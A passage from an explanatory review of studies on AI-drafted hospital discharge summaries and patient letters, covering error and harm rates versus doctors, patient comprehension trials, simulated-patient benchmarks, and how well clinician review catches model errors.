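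| Inaccuracies per narrative | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Hallucinations per narrative | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Harm score per error (0 to 7) | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| Harm score for the whole narrative (0 to 7) | 0.36 | 0.84 |

GPT-4 Turbo's errors were on average no more harmful than doctors' errors, but the model made 60% more errors, and reviewers rated its narratives more than twice as harmful overall. The average harm per error does not show this difference. Reviewers' preferences didn't show it either, since they liked both kinds of narrative about equally.

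The gap of about half a point is small, and both averages are below the score for mild distress. Serious errors were about equally common, with six of the model's errors and five of the doctors' scoring 4 or more. Ten of these 11 were omissions, as were two of the three most severe errors in the emergency study. These numbers are small, but they are evidence against the view that omissions are the milder problem.

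The largest comparison comes from five hospital sites in London. *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) compared 645 summaries drafted by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with 649 that clinicians had written for other stays. According to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, 12 doctors who routinely write such documents rated the summaries without knowing their origin. They approved 92% of the AI drafts and 70% of the clinicians' summaries with only minor changes.

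The AI summaries also did better on potential harm. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of them scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, against 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For requested actions and plans after discharge, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

Yesil plausibly attributes the doctors' poor results to fragmented records and work under pressure. The reviewers also judged the summaries against the electronic record, so correct details that a doctor learned at the bedside but that were missing from the record can be counted as errors. The AI's rate is lower than the doctors', but it is still high if more than a quarter of its drafts reach a score of 3. Imperial College London notes that the AI summaries sometimes contained incorrect information.

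The newest model in these comparisons is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Researchers at Stony Brook University in New York State used it to summarize 60 past hospital stays for the clinicians who would take over the patients' care (Spangler, 2026, *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better*). The stays were in internal medicine and lasted 7 to 21 days, according to a Russian-language news report (Гринько, 2026, *ИИ помог улучшить качество выписок из больницы*).

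Physician reviewers compared AI-written and doctor-written summaries of each case. They preferred the AI's 95% of the time and judged them easier to understand, to communicate to patients and caregivers, and to use for follow-up care. They also found fewer clinically relevant omissions in the AI's summaries. The reviewers estimated the potential for harm and its likelihood, the two parts of the definition that UCSF's scale combines. Neither differed significantly between the AI's summaries and the doctors'.

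The near-unanimous preference came with no measurable gain in safety. With 60 cases, the study could have missed a real difference in either direction. Rachel Wong, one of its lead researchers, told *Newsday* that the AI writes in a way "that won't miss things", a stronger claim than the study's finding of fewer omissions.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (2026), a small randomized trial with simulated cases, found a similar split between quality and harm. Discharge summaries that a language model wrote alone received the lowest ratings in most areas of quality, but their ratings for possible harm were comparable to those of summaries that clinicians wrote alone.

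### When the reader is a patient

These comparisons show that the usual documents contain serious errors too. The harm scores are harder to apply to patients' letters, because the reviewers judged documents for professional readers.

The same error carries more risk in a letter to a patient than in one to a family doctor, because the patient is more likely to act on it. If a letter mistakenly doubles a dose of carbamazepine, the doctor can question it, but the patient has good reason to follow it. The worst possible outcome is the same for both readers.

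The harm from an invented follow-up plan depends partly on who reads it. In the emergency study, GPT-4 invented details of specialist follow-up 11 times, such as visits to rheumatology and neurology that nobody had arranged. A family doctor can look for the referral and make one if necessary, but a patient may wait weeks for a call from a clinic that never received a referral.

Some errors matter less to patients. In that study, GPT-4 most often omitted positive findings from the physical examination, which patients seldom need. Seven hallucinations were advice on when to return to the emergency department, which the note did not contain. Adding this advice was an error in a summary of the note, but it would help a patient if it were sound. Patients can also catch mistakes that a stranger would miss, such as the wrong knee or an allergy they have never had.

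The UCSF inpatient study is also limited because its narratives covered the history and hospital course but not the medication list or instructions for home, which are the parts a patient acts on. An omission from the medication list can leave a patient without a drug, which is more serious than the confusion an omission from the history might cause.

Comparing AI and doctors as writers for other doctors does not establish which of them writes safer letters to patients. Without an AI letter, many patients would receive only the doctor's summary. Stanceski and colleagues cite research in which only a third of discharge summaries contained patient-centred information. A useful trial would therefore compare patients who receive the usual documents with patients who receive the same documents plus an AI letter.

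### Disagreement between reviewers

As at NYU, reviewers in other studies have agreed more on what a text contains than on how good it is. In the study by Stanceski and colleagues, the two investigators agreed closely on whether a text included every medicine (kappa 0.89) and whether it added any (0.85), but only modestly on the same questions about follow-up actions (0.52 and 0.57). Agreement on the percentage of medicines that were correct was also modest, with an intraclass correlation of 0.44, where 1 means identical ratings.

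The investigators settled the severity of each safety issue by discussion, so the final ratings do not show how much their initial judgments differed. In the emergency study, one physician assigned every harm score, so there was no second rating to compare.

Raw percent agreement can overstate how consistently reviewers identify errors. The residents in that study agreed more than 90% of the time on whether an error was present, but high agreement is easy to reach when most entries are blank. If two reviewers each flagged 4% of the sections and never flagged the same one, they would still agree on 92% of the sections.

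For the inpatient study, UCSF trained its 14 error reviewers on two practice cases, and eight then met the criteria for retraining. When both reviewers found the same error, the team averaged their harm scores. If one scored it 6 and the other 1, the team recorded 3.5 and did not count the error among those with potential for permanent harm. A hospital that wants to find dangerous letters should look at the highest score as well as the average.

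*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (2026) also reports low agreement between physicians, here on the quality of German-language notes that three open models (Mixtral 8×7B, Mixtral 8×22B and LLaMA 3.1 70B) wrote for clinicians. Notes on simpler cases consistently received better ratings. This is a reason for caution about the results from UCSF's short stays and from the London stays, which had a median length of three days.

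Harm scores from separate studies are not interchangeable either. If the London reviewers had used UCSF's scale, the 45.1% of clinicians' summaries that scored 3 or more would put the average for all their summaries at 1.35 or higher, almost four times UCSF's average of 0.36 for doctors' narratives. The London summaries are unlikely to be that much more harmful. The scales, documents or reviewers' habits probably differ, so the useful comparison is between the AI and the doctors within each study.

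### Rare errors in small samples

The most dangerous errors may be rare, and studies of this size can easily miss them. The table gives the probability that a sample contains no severe error, for two hypothetical error rates. The sample sizes come from the Stony Brook study, the UCSF and GPT-3.5 studies, and the AI summaries in London.

| Texts in the sample | If 1 text in 100 has a severe error | If 1 text in 1,000 has one |
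|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 645 | 0.2% | 52% |

If one letter in 1,000 contained a severe error, a hospital that sends 20,000 letters a year would send 20 dangerous ones. A study of 100 letters would probably find none. Even the London study would have had only about a 50% chance of including one, and its reviewers might have missed it.

When a sample of *n* texts contains no severe errors, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 100 letters, that is 3%, or up to 600 of the 20,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, reviewers would need about 3,000 letters with no severe errors.

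Reviewers are more likely to find severe errors if they choose high-risk cases, such as patients who have just changed blood thinners or whose kidney disease limits which drugs they can take. The error rate in such a sample would not apply to all patients, but reviewers would see what can go wrong.

### No counts of injuries

The GPT-3.5, UCSF, London and Stony Brook studies all used records of past stays. The AI texts never reached those patients and could not have injured anyone, so the results are judgements about what might have happened.

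Studies of live use are beginning. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital doctors used a system based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft hospital-course summaries for clinicians. The researchers reported a low potential for harm, but this is also an estimate, not a count of injured patients.

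Injuries from AI-written summaries are difficult to count because patients have gone home and medication mistakes are common even without AI. Stanceski and colleagues cite evidence that more than half of patients misunderstand the purpose, dose or frequency of their medicines after discharge. If a patient takes both blood thinners and bleeds, the cause could be the letter, an old box of tablets at home or a hurried conversation on the ward.

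A randomized trial could separate the letter's effect from other causes of harm, but it would have to be large. Suppose 2% of patients have a serious medication injury after discharge and a new letter raises this to 2.5%. Researchers would need about 14,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level. A hospital with 20,000 discharges a year would need well over a year to fill both groups, even if every patient took part, although the increase would injure 100 more of its patients annually.

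Hospitals that use AI-written discharge summaries could record events that come before an injury, such as a pharmacist correcting an instruction, a patient phoning about a drug that the summary did not mention, or a clinic turning away someone without an appointment. These events are more common than injuries, and staff can trace each one to a sentence in the summary while the patient still has it.

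## What patients understand

Whether a wrong instruction harms a patient depends partly on how the patient interprets the letter. Patients sometimes misread a correct letter or fully understand one that is wrong. In studies, "understanding" can mean a reader's feeling of having understood, a grasp of the text, or knowledge of what is true of the reader's own case, and a patient can have one of these without another.

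### Feeling sure and being right

Suppose a patient reads version B of the blood-thinner instruction, which wrongly tells them to keep taking warfarin as well as apixaban. A researcher could check their understanding in three ways.

| What the researcher checks | Patient's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How well the patient feels they understood | "Very well" | Top rating |
| Which blood thinners the letter tells them to take | "Warfarin and apixaban" | Correct |
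| Which blood thinners the hospital prescribed, according to the record | "Warfarin and apixaban" | Wrong |

The second and third checks can use the same question and get the same answer. They differ only in whether the answer is marked against the letter or the source record. A study that marks answers against the AI-written letter can therefore report excellent comprehension even if the letter is dangerous.

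Ratings are the easiest of the three to collect, so many studies rely on them. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, 2026) reports parents' and physicians' ratings of the same texts. In July 2025, GPT-4o mini summarized the changes between two consecutive daily notes for each of 50 children in a heart intensive care unit in California. These were updates during a stay, not discharge texts. Ten parents of heart patients, none with medical training, and eight paediatric cardiologists scored the summaries from 1 to 4 and could see the original notes as they did so.

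The parents' ratings averaged 3.36 for readability and between 3.25 and 3.36 for helpfulness. The physicians rated helpfulness to families significantly lower, at 2.97. They also gave 3.19 for accuracy and 3.04 for completeness, but the parents rated neither, so the study cannot show whether parents would have noticed the faults that physicians marked down. It did not test what the parents had understood, and the summaries were about other people's children. The parents' ratings are still evidence about wording, because they found the texts easy to read even though the Flesch-Kincaid grade was 10.6 and the prompt had asked for grades six to eight.

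Patients can find a text easier to read and still be misled by it. In a Munich trial of simplified CT reports for 200 cancer patients, average reading time fell from seven minutes to two and patients found the reports easier to read, according to the science news service idw. However, The ASCO Post reports that the AI model also introduced clinically relevant errors.

### Patient actors in Tübingen

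Holderried and colleagues tested what readers could report in their own words, using the three invented letters from the earlier Tübingen study and GPT-4's version of each. Between May and September 2024, 48 people who had trained to play patients for medical teaching each took on one of the three cases. They read the standard letter and the GPT-4 letter in random order and answered open questions after each.

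The answer key was the doctors' list from that study, which had 24 safety-related points per letter. Two clinicians, who did not know which letter an answer came from, rated each point as fully reported, partly reported or missing. Their ratings agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.97).

| Points fully reported | After the standard letter | After the GPT-4 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 50.8% | 66.9% |
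| Organisation, such as follow-up appointments | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Preventing complications | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Lifestyle and managing the disease | 39.7% | 42.6% |
| All points | 38.5% | 45.7% |

Readers missed 24.3% of the points after the GPT-4 letter and 34.8% after the standard one. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between readers and between points, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with the GPT-4 letter (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.08).

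Readers' better understanding of medicines probably came from GPT-4's explanations, such as a sentence saying that metformin and empagliflozin help control blood sugar. The standard letter listed medicines in a condensed table without explanation. The difference for lifestyle advice was not statistically significant. Readers missed 37% of the points about complications with GPT-4's version and 51% with the standard letter, but most of the improvement consisted of partial answers.

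Readers of the GPT-4 letter fully reported 51% of the facts but 40% of the points that required them to explain or interpret something. Of the six points that at least half the readers missed, five required explanation or interpretation. The hardest tasks included linking the symptoms of low blood sugar to the right response and recognising that dehydration can harm the kidneys.

The actors could scroll back through the letter while they answered, so these scores do not depend on memory. They still gave a full account of fewer than half the points. They were not ill and had experience of medical conversations, and 24 of the 38 whose education the researchers recorded had a university degree. Holderried and colleagues expect real patients to understand less of both letters.

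#### The five missing points

GPT-4 left five of the 72 points out of its letters, and the researchers excluded those five from the analysis of both kinds of letter. The scores therefore don't reflect that the GPT-4 letters omitted information the standard letters included.

The percentages cover only the 67 points that GPT-4 kept, so they measure how well readers understood those points. That is a fair way to compare wording, but a hospital that replaces one letter with the other needs to know how much readers would understand of all 72 points the doctors wanted them to know.

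Holderried and colleagues report that an analysis of all 72 points left the overall pattern unchanged, but they give no percentages. About 16 people read each case, so the five excluded points would add roughly 80 ratings per type of letter. If readers of the GPT-4 letter reported none of these points, and readers of the standard letter did as well on them as on the rest, the share of points fully reported would be roughly 42.5% for the GPT-4 letter and 38.5% for the standard letter. The gain would shrink from about seven percentage points to four, and the share missed after the GPT-4 letter would rise from 24.3% to nearly 30%.

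The GPT-4 letter would still do better on average, but one missing drug warning could outweigh that gain for the patient who needed it.

### Two studies in Turin

*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* reports two larger 2023 studies by University of Turin researchers. In each, GPT-4 rewrote an invented Italian letter about chronic lung disease, and nobody edited the result. One study analysed answers from 341 adults who volunteered through social media, and the other analysed answers from 791 medical and nursing students. Each person read either the original or the rewritten letter and answered questions about the diagnosis, treatment, tests and follow-up.

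The survey software assigned each participant a version based on whether their age was odd or even. This is not true randomisation, because anyone who knows the rule can predict the assignment. However, having an odd or even age is unlikely to affect how well someone reads, and the participants did not know that there were two versions. A more important difference between the online groups was that the GPT-4 group included more people with a healthcare background.

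| | Online adults | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | 5 | 6 |
| Median score, original letter | 2 | 3 |
| Median score, GPT-4 letter | 4 | 4 |
| Gain after adjustment, in points | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.16 to 1.61 | 0.75 to 1.09 |

Most of the advantage remained after adjusting for age, gender, health literacy and other characteristics, including healthcare background among the online adults and course and year of study among the students. Online readers without a healthcare background gained most, with their median rising from 1 with the original to 3.5 with the GPT-4 letter. They then did about as well as healthcare workers who read the original, who had a median of 3.

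Adjustment cannot supply the answers of people who dropped out. Of the 460 adults who started the online study, 119 did not finish the comprehension questions, in about equal proportions for the two letters. The average difference before adjustment was 1.52 points, and the researchers calculated that the missing answers could have moved it to anywhere from −0.17 to 2.42. A difference of −0.17 would require everyone who abandoned the GPT-4 letter to have scored 0 and everyone who abandoned the original to have scored 5. This is very unlikely, because the median for the original was 2.

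The test's weaknesses are a better reason for caution. The researchers had not validated the questions beforehand, and the people who scored the open answers knew which letter each participant had read. The test also covered only one illness, and none of the participants were reading about their own care.

GPT-4 did not help people find the date of the follow-up appointment in either study. The researchers think the original already stated the date clearly. Hospitals could leave sentences that patients already understand unchanged in their own letters, since rewriting them brings no benefit and adds a chance of error.

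The Turin letters are also a good test of readability formulas. Gulpease is an Italian index from 0 to 100, with higher scores for easier text. The GPT-4 letter given to the online adults scored 48.6 and the original scored 49.9. By this measure the GPT-4 letter was slightly harder, yet its readers' median score was twice as high. Much of the gain probably came from better organisation and explicit explanations, which Gulpease doesn't measure.

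### Patients at Duke

Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, measured both how well patients understood discharge summaries and how well they felt they understood them. Between December 2023 and February 2024, they recruited adults through the patient portal of Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. GPT-4 had rewritten discharge summaries on pneumonia, heart failure, stroke and ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The prompt asked for a detailed summary for a patient with low health literacy. Each participant read two original summaries and two rewritten ones.

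After each text, participants answered four multiple-choice questions: why the patient was in hospital, what happened there, which medicine was part of the treatment afterwards, and why the patient needed to see a specialist. They also rated their own understanding.

| Average per text | Original | GPT-4 version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 16 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
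| Reading time | 324 seconds | 158 seconds |

Readers of the original summaries rated their own understanding at 79% of the maximum but answered fewer than half the questions correctly. The two scales are not equivalent, so the size of the gap means little, but the ratings were clearly a poor guide to how much readers had missed. With the new version, tested understanding rose by 61% and self-rated understanding by only 18%. A study that used ratings alone would have underestimated both the problem with the originals and the benefit of the new version.

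The prompt targeted patients with limited health literacy, but the participants were mixed. Only 10% had low confidence with medical forms, 30% had low confidence with health information, and 29% had less than a bachelor's degree. The gains were larger among people who reported little health knowledge. After adjustment for other measures of health literacy, Black patients scored 0.63 points lower than White patients on the original summaries and 0.22 points lower on the rewritten ones.

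The people who find these texts hardest to understand may be missing from these results. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site, 1,039 people enrolled and 553 finished, and those who dropped out were more likely to be Black and to lack a bachelor's degree. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through an online portal probably favoured confident readers. Everyone who finished had read both kinds of text, so dropout does not account for the gain, but the size of the gain among those who dropped out is unknown.

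### Language models in the patient's role

Recruiting human readers is slow and expensive, and a hospital cannot recruit 500 of them each time it changes a prompt. Some researchers therefore ask language models to answer as patients would, as in DischargeSim, the benchmark in which a simulated patient takes an exam.

*Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' answers to questions about discharge summaries with those of 99 people from an online panel. The texts were the sections written for patients in four MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. One was short and simple, one short and difficult, one long and simple, and one long and difficult. Each person read three of the texts and answered ten questions about each. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same questions in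 the role of a patient of a given age, gender, ethnicity and level of education.

For each question, the researchers measured how many steps along the list of options separated each model's most common answer from the readers' most common answer. An average of 0 means the two matched on every question. On the eight questions about the summary's content, every model's answers were further from those of readers without a college degree than from those of readers with one.

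| Average distance on content questions | Readers without a degree | Readers with a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| One half of the people against the other half | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The education gap averages about 0.1, but the last row suggests that some of it may not come from the models. When the researchers randomly split the human readers into halves, the halves also differed more among readers without a degree, by 0.08. On a second measure, which used all the answers instead of only the most common one, two models were closer to the less-educated readers and two were further away. So the content questions give only weak evidence that models simulate less-educated readers worse.

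It is stronger for how clear readers found the text, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose distance was 1.63 for readers without a degree and 0.75 for those with one. When the model played a less-educated patient, it tended to rate the summaries as unclear, but the most common answer from real less-educated readers was "very clear" on three of the four summaries. Those readers may not have understood the text, as the Duke results show, but their answers do mean that the model was simulating a stereotype.

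All four models chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" too rarely. On three of the four summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered questions like "Do you know your diagnosis?" by saying it had found the information, while between 54% and 87% of people answered that they did not know or that the summary did not provide it. This was partly because the prompt required the models to reply with only one letter. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained its reasoning first, its answers on one summary came much closer to people's, but GPT-5.2's hardly changed.

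For a hospital, this is the more serious failure, because a simulated reader that always finds the diagnosis will pass a letter in which most patients cannot find it. The choice of model makes a large difference, however. On questions of this type, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer matched people's most common answer 83% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The questions limit what the study can show about comprehension, because someone who answers "yes" to "Do you know your diagnosis?" may have the wrong diagnosis in mind. Even a model that perfectly matched people's answers to such questions would predict only what they believe they know.

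#### What DischargeBench is good for

In *DischargeBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on explaining a discharge plan in conversation. The models explained 320 cases from MIMIC-IV to simulated patients played by Llama 3.3 70B. These patients varied in education, health literacy, memory of their medical history and personality.

After the conversation, the simulated patient answers six open questions on topics such as the diagnosis, the new medicines and when to return to hospital. Before the questions, the software deletes the clinical details from the patient's instructions, so the answers have to come from the conversation. Another model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, compares each answer with the discharge note and gives 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly correct and 0 for wrong. Because the answers are graded against the note, a patient who repeats a false statement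 from the conversation should lose marks, which makes the design better in this respect than a test based on the AI's own text.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 0.72. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, below the far smaller Qwen3-4B at 0.55. Every model did worst with distrustful patients. GPT-5.5 scored 0.80 with neutral patients and 0.53 with distrustful ones. Five of the eight models scored below 0.5 with distrustful patients, mostly because the simulated patient could not restate its diagnosis.

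Nobody has checked these scores against real patients. Two emergency physicians talked with 48 of the simulated patients and found them realistic in at least 91% of their ratings, but a simulated patient can seem realistic without forgetting or misunderstanding what a real one would. Jang and colleagues call the benchmark a screening step before human evaluation, and it suits that purpose. A hospital could use it to reject weak systems, or to retest a system on the same cases after the supplier updates its model.

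The benchmark tests conversations, but the method could also screen letters if the simulated patient read the text instead. A low score would then be more informative than a high one. If a capable language model playing a neutral, attentive patient cannot name the new blood thinner after reading a letter, the letter has probably left it out, and a reviewer should check. A frightened 80-year-old may still miss the drug's name in a letter where the model finds it.

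### Trials with patients about to go home

In most studies so far, participants read about someone else's illness. Patients reading their own summaries are often tired or worried, but they also know why they came to hospital and can ask a nurse.

*Effects of large language model-generated, patient-oriented discharge summaries on patient activation* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 128 inpatients in Wuppertal, Germany, in early 2025. Half received the standard summary, and half received a version that GPT-4o wrote for patients and the treating physician reviewed. At discharge, the second group scored 9.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 15.1) on the Patient Activation Measure, a questionnaire in which patients rate their own knowledge, skills and confidence in looking after their health. The result is good evidence that they felt better prepared,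 but a patient who was confident about the wrong dose could also score well.

*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two trials in Dresden, each with 300 neurosurgery patients. AI-INFOCARE is for outpatients who are about to discuss treatment, and AI-MEDTALK is for patients going home after an operation. In each trial, half the patients will receive a plain-language version of their referral or discharge document before they talk to the doctor. A system based on Anthropic's Claude will write this version, and a person will check it against the source.

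The main outcome in Hasani and colleagues' protocol is the patient's rating of the conversation with the doctor. Understanding is a secondary outcome, and patients rate their own on a single five-point item after the conversation, so the score will reflect both the text and the doctor's explanation. The team expected to publish results in summer 2026. One member is affiliated with the company that makes the system, as disclosed in the protocol.

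A Munich trial with 150 cancer patients uses a "Patient Comprehension Score" as its main outcome. According to the trial-tracking site Syfrah (2026), the score is the average of five ratings that patients give after reading, so it too measures how well they feel they understood. The trial is due to finish collecting its main results at the end of December 2026.

None of these outcomes would detect a patient who has correctly understood a wrong instruction. A paediatric trial, covered in the next section, checked understanding against the record. In an adult trial, a nurse could ask each patient before they leave which medicines they will take at home, how often and why, and compare the answers with the letter and the discharge prescription.

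Patients' answers need to be compared with both the letter and the prescription because the two comparisons reveal different faults. If a patient's answer matches the letter but not the prescription, the letter is wrong. If it matches neither, the patient has probably misread the letter or relied on old habits. If it matches the prescription but not the letter, somebody on the ward has probably corrected the mistake in conversation, but the next patient may not get that correction.

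## Clinician review before the text reaches the patient

Most studies conclude that a clinician must check the text before it reaches the patient. A nurse who asks patients about their tablets as they leave can also catch a wrong instruction, but only at the last moment. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, the small trial with simulated cases at Kyoto University Hospital, calls clinician review "an essential step rather than an optional safeguard". How much the review protects patients depends on what the clinician does with the draft.

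### Signing and checking

A clinician can sign off on a draft after a full check or just a glance, and the signature looks the same either way. A full check means comparing each statement in the draft with the source record, then going through the record for anything the patient needs that the draft leaves out.

Checking every statement is slow. The clinicians who labelled statements to test VeriFact, the fact-checking system, took about two and a half minutes per judgement. At that rate, a letter with 30 statements would take 75 minutes to check, while Stanford (2026) estimates that writing a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes. A doctor who treated the patient would be much faster because they could confirm many statements from memory, but they may remember a dose that has since changed.

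Reviewers can also approve drafts that have serious faults. In the London study, they approved 92% of the AI drafts with only minor changes, yet 26.2% of the drafts scored 3 or more for potential harm. At least 18% of the drafts must therefore have been approved despite scoring 3 or more, although the minor changes may have removed some of the danger.

### A trial in a paediatric emergency department

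A preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026 reports a randomised trial of what clinicians catch when they review real drafts. Yesil (2026) gives the main results in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children going home from one paediatric emergency department to two groups. For one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from the standard template. For the other, an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, and a clinician reviewed it before sign-off. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI-assisted ones.

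The main outcome was how well families' understanding at follow-up agreed with the record. The difference between the groups was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). If the score is a proportion, the trial could have missed a gain or loss of about ten percentage points. Nearly a quarter of the children are also missing from the analysis, and their families may have understood less than those included.

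The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, which looks like diligent review. Their success depended on the type of error.

| Errors in the AI drafts | Present | Corrected | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |
| Both types | 44 | 24 (55%) | 20 |

The percentages are rough because there were only 22 errors of each type. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference is probably real.

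Reviewers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. But only 58 of those records began as AI drafts, so the true rate of such discrepancies among AI-drafted records could be as high as 5% (by the rule of thumb 3 ÷ *n*). The records were also written for physicians, and the same error would carry more risk in a letter to a parent.

### Why a wrong expansion looks right

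Suppose a patient's record lists "MS", meaning mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and the model writes, "You have multiple sclerosis." The sentence is grammatical, names a real disease and appears where a diagnosis belongs. A reviewer who checks the record finds "MS", which matches the initials. To catch the error, the reviewer has to remember that "MS" has another meaning and work out which one the doctor intended.

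An unsupported addition is easier to spot than a wrong expansion. If the letter adds a penicillin allergy, a doctor who knows the patient may be surprised, and a search of the record will find no mention of it. This probably explains why clinicians in the trial removed most additions but missed most wrong expansions, though the trial's counts do not establish it.

Automatic scores would not reliably catch the mistake either. Writing "multiple sclerosis" instead of "mitral stenosis" adds one syllable, which raises the Flesch-Kincaid grade of a 400-word letter by 0.03. If the reference spells out the right disease, the two wrong words lower ROUGE-1 by about 0.005. If the reference is a doctor's summary that also uses "MS", neither expansion matches it, so both get the same ROUGE score, and a letter that leaves "MS" unexplained scores higher. BERTScore would give each expansion some credit for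 similarity to "MS", but it doesn't compare either one with the patient's record.

Hospital software could make these errors easier to see by printing the original abbreviation beside each expansion in the reviewer's copy. It could also leave any abbreviation with several common meanings for the clinician to expand.

### What an edit count contains

Suppose two clinicians review version B of the blood-thinner instruction, which wrongly tells the patient to keep taking warfarin. The first changes "Keep" to "Stop" and signs. The second changes "Call us" to "Phone the ward" and "see" to "notice", and signs. The second clinician made twice as many edits but missed the error, so a patient who follows that version will take both drugs.

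An edit count includes corrections, style changes and any new mistakes the reviewer introduces, but not the errors the reviewer misses. A low count can therefore come from a good draft or a careless review, and a high count from a bad draft or a reviewer with firm views on wording.

In a study at NYU Langone, residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written hospital-course summaries than of the physician-written ones, but the senior physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI summaries. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* describes the design, which used general medicine admissions from December 2023. Ten residents read each patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to edit two summaries for clinicians, one by a physician and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating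 ‘automation bias’* reports that the model was part of the Epic record system and that the study covered 100 admissions.

Automation bias means trusting polished AI output and overlooking its mistakes. The residents did not know who had written each summary, so they cannot have trusted the text because a machine wrote it. Its fluency was probably enough to make them overlook mistakes. Telling clinicians that a draft came from a model might make them more careful, but this study did not test that.

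Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarizes a study of AI-drafted messages in which physicians spent the most time per message editing clinical interpretations, but the most time overall on scheduling edits, which were frequent. A hospital that judged its system by total editing time would therefore give more weight to scheduling than to clinical interpretation.

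Some studies do not record editing. *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease* compared AI-assisted and conventional instructions for the same 101 patients but did not systematically measure how much physicians changed the drafts, so its results cannot separate the model's contribution from the physicians'.

### When editing lowers the score

Errors remained after review in the NYU and paediatric studies. A South Korean study raises the possibility that review can also remove something useful. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), Song, Park and colleagues tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B at a large hospital in Seoul. They had trained it further on medical text and 592 of the hospital's emergency cases. It wrote notes for the medical record, not for patients to read at home.

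Six emergency physicians wrote notes on 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same cases in a different order. Three other emergency physicians rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was written.

| Average rating | Written by hand | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
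| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited drafts scored higher than the handwritten notes on every measure. But editing lowered completeness and correctness slightly, raised conciseness and left clinical utility unchanged. The physicians seem to have cut detail for brevity, which may suit a busy colleague. In a letter to a patient, similar cuts could remove the explanation of why a drug matters.

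The losses of 0.11 and 0.07 points are small and may not be real. Each rater saw every unedited draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and may have recognised it. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, the drafts and edited notes no longer differed significantly in completeness or correctness. The raters also agreed poorly on correctness, with an intraclass correlation of 0.39. The result is weak evidence that editing makes notes worse, but editing did not appear to make these notes more correct on average.

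An audit of the 50 drafts did find one clear benefit of review. Five of the six physicians removed a splint and a dressing that one draft recorded but the patient had never received. The least experienced physician left them in. The audit also found six omissions, and the physicians' handwritten notes on those cases lacked the same item 21 times out of 36. Song and colleagues take this to mean that the missing details were not critical, but it also means that a doctor reviewing from habit would often not notice the omissions.

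The team scored the edited notes with ROUGE-L and BERTScore to measure how much each physician had changed the draft. On average, the edited notes were closer to the model's draft (ROUGE-L 0.83) than to the same physician's handwritten note (0.69). One physician rewrote far more, with a ROUGE-L of 0.54 against the draft. These scores measure how much of the draft's text survived, so the draft with the invented splint would score highest if nobody corrected it.

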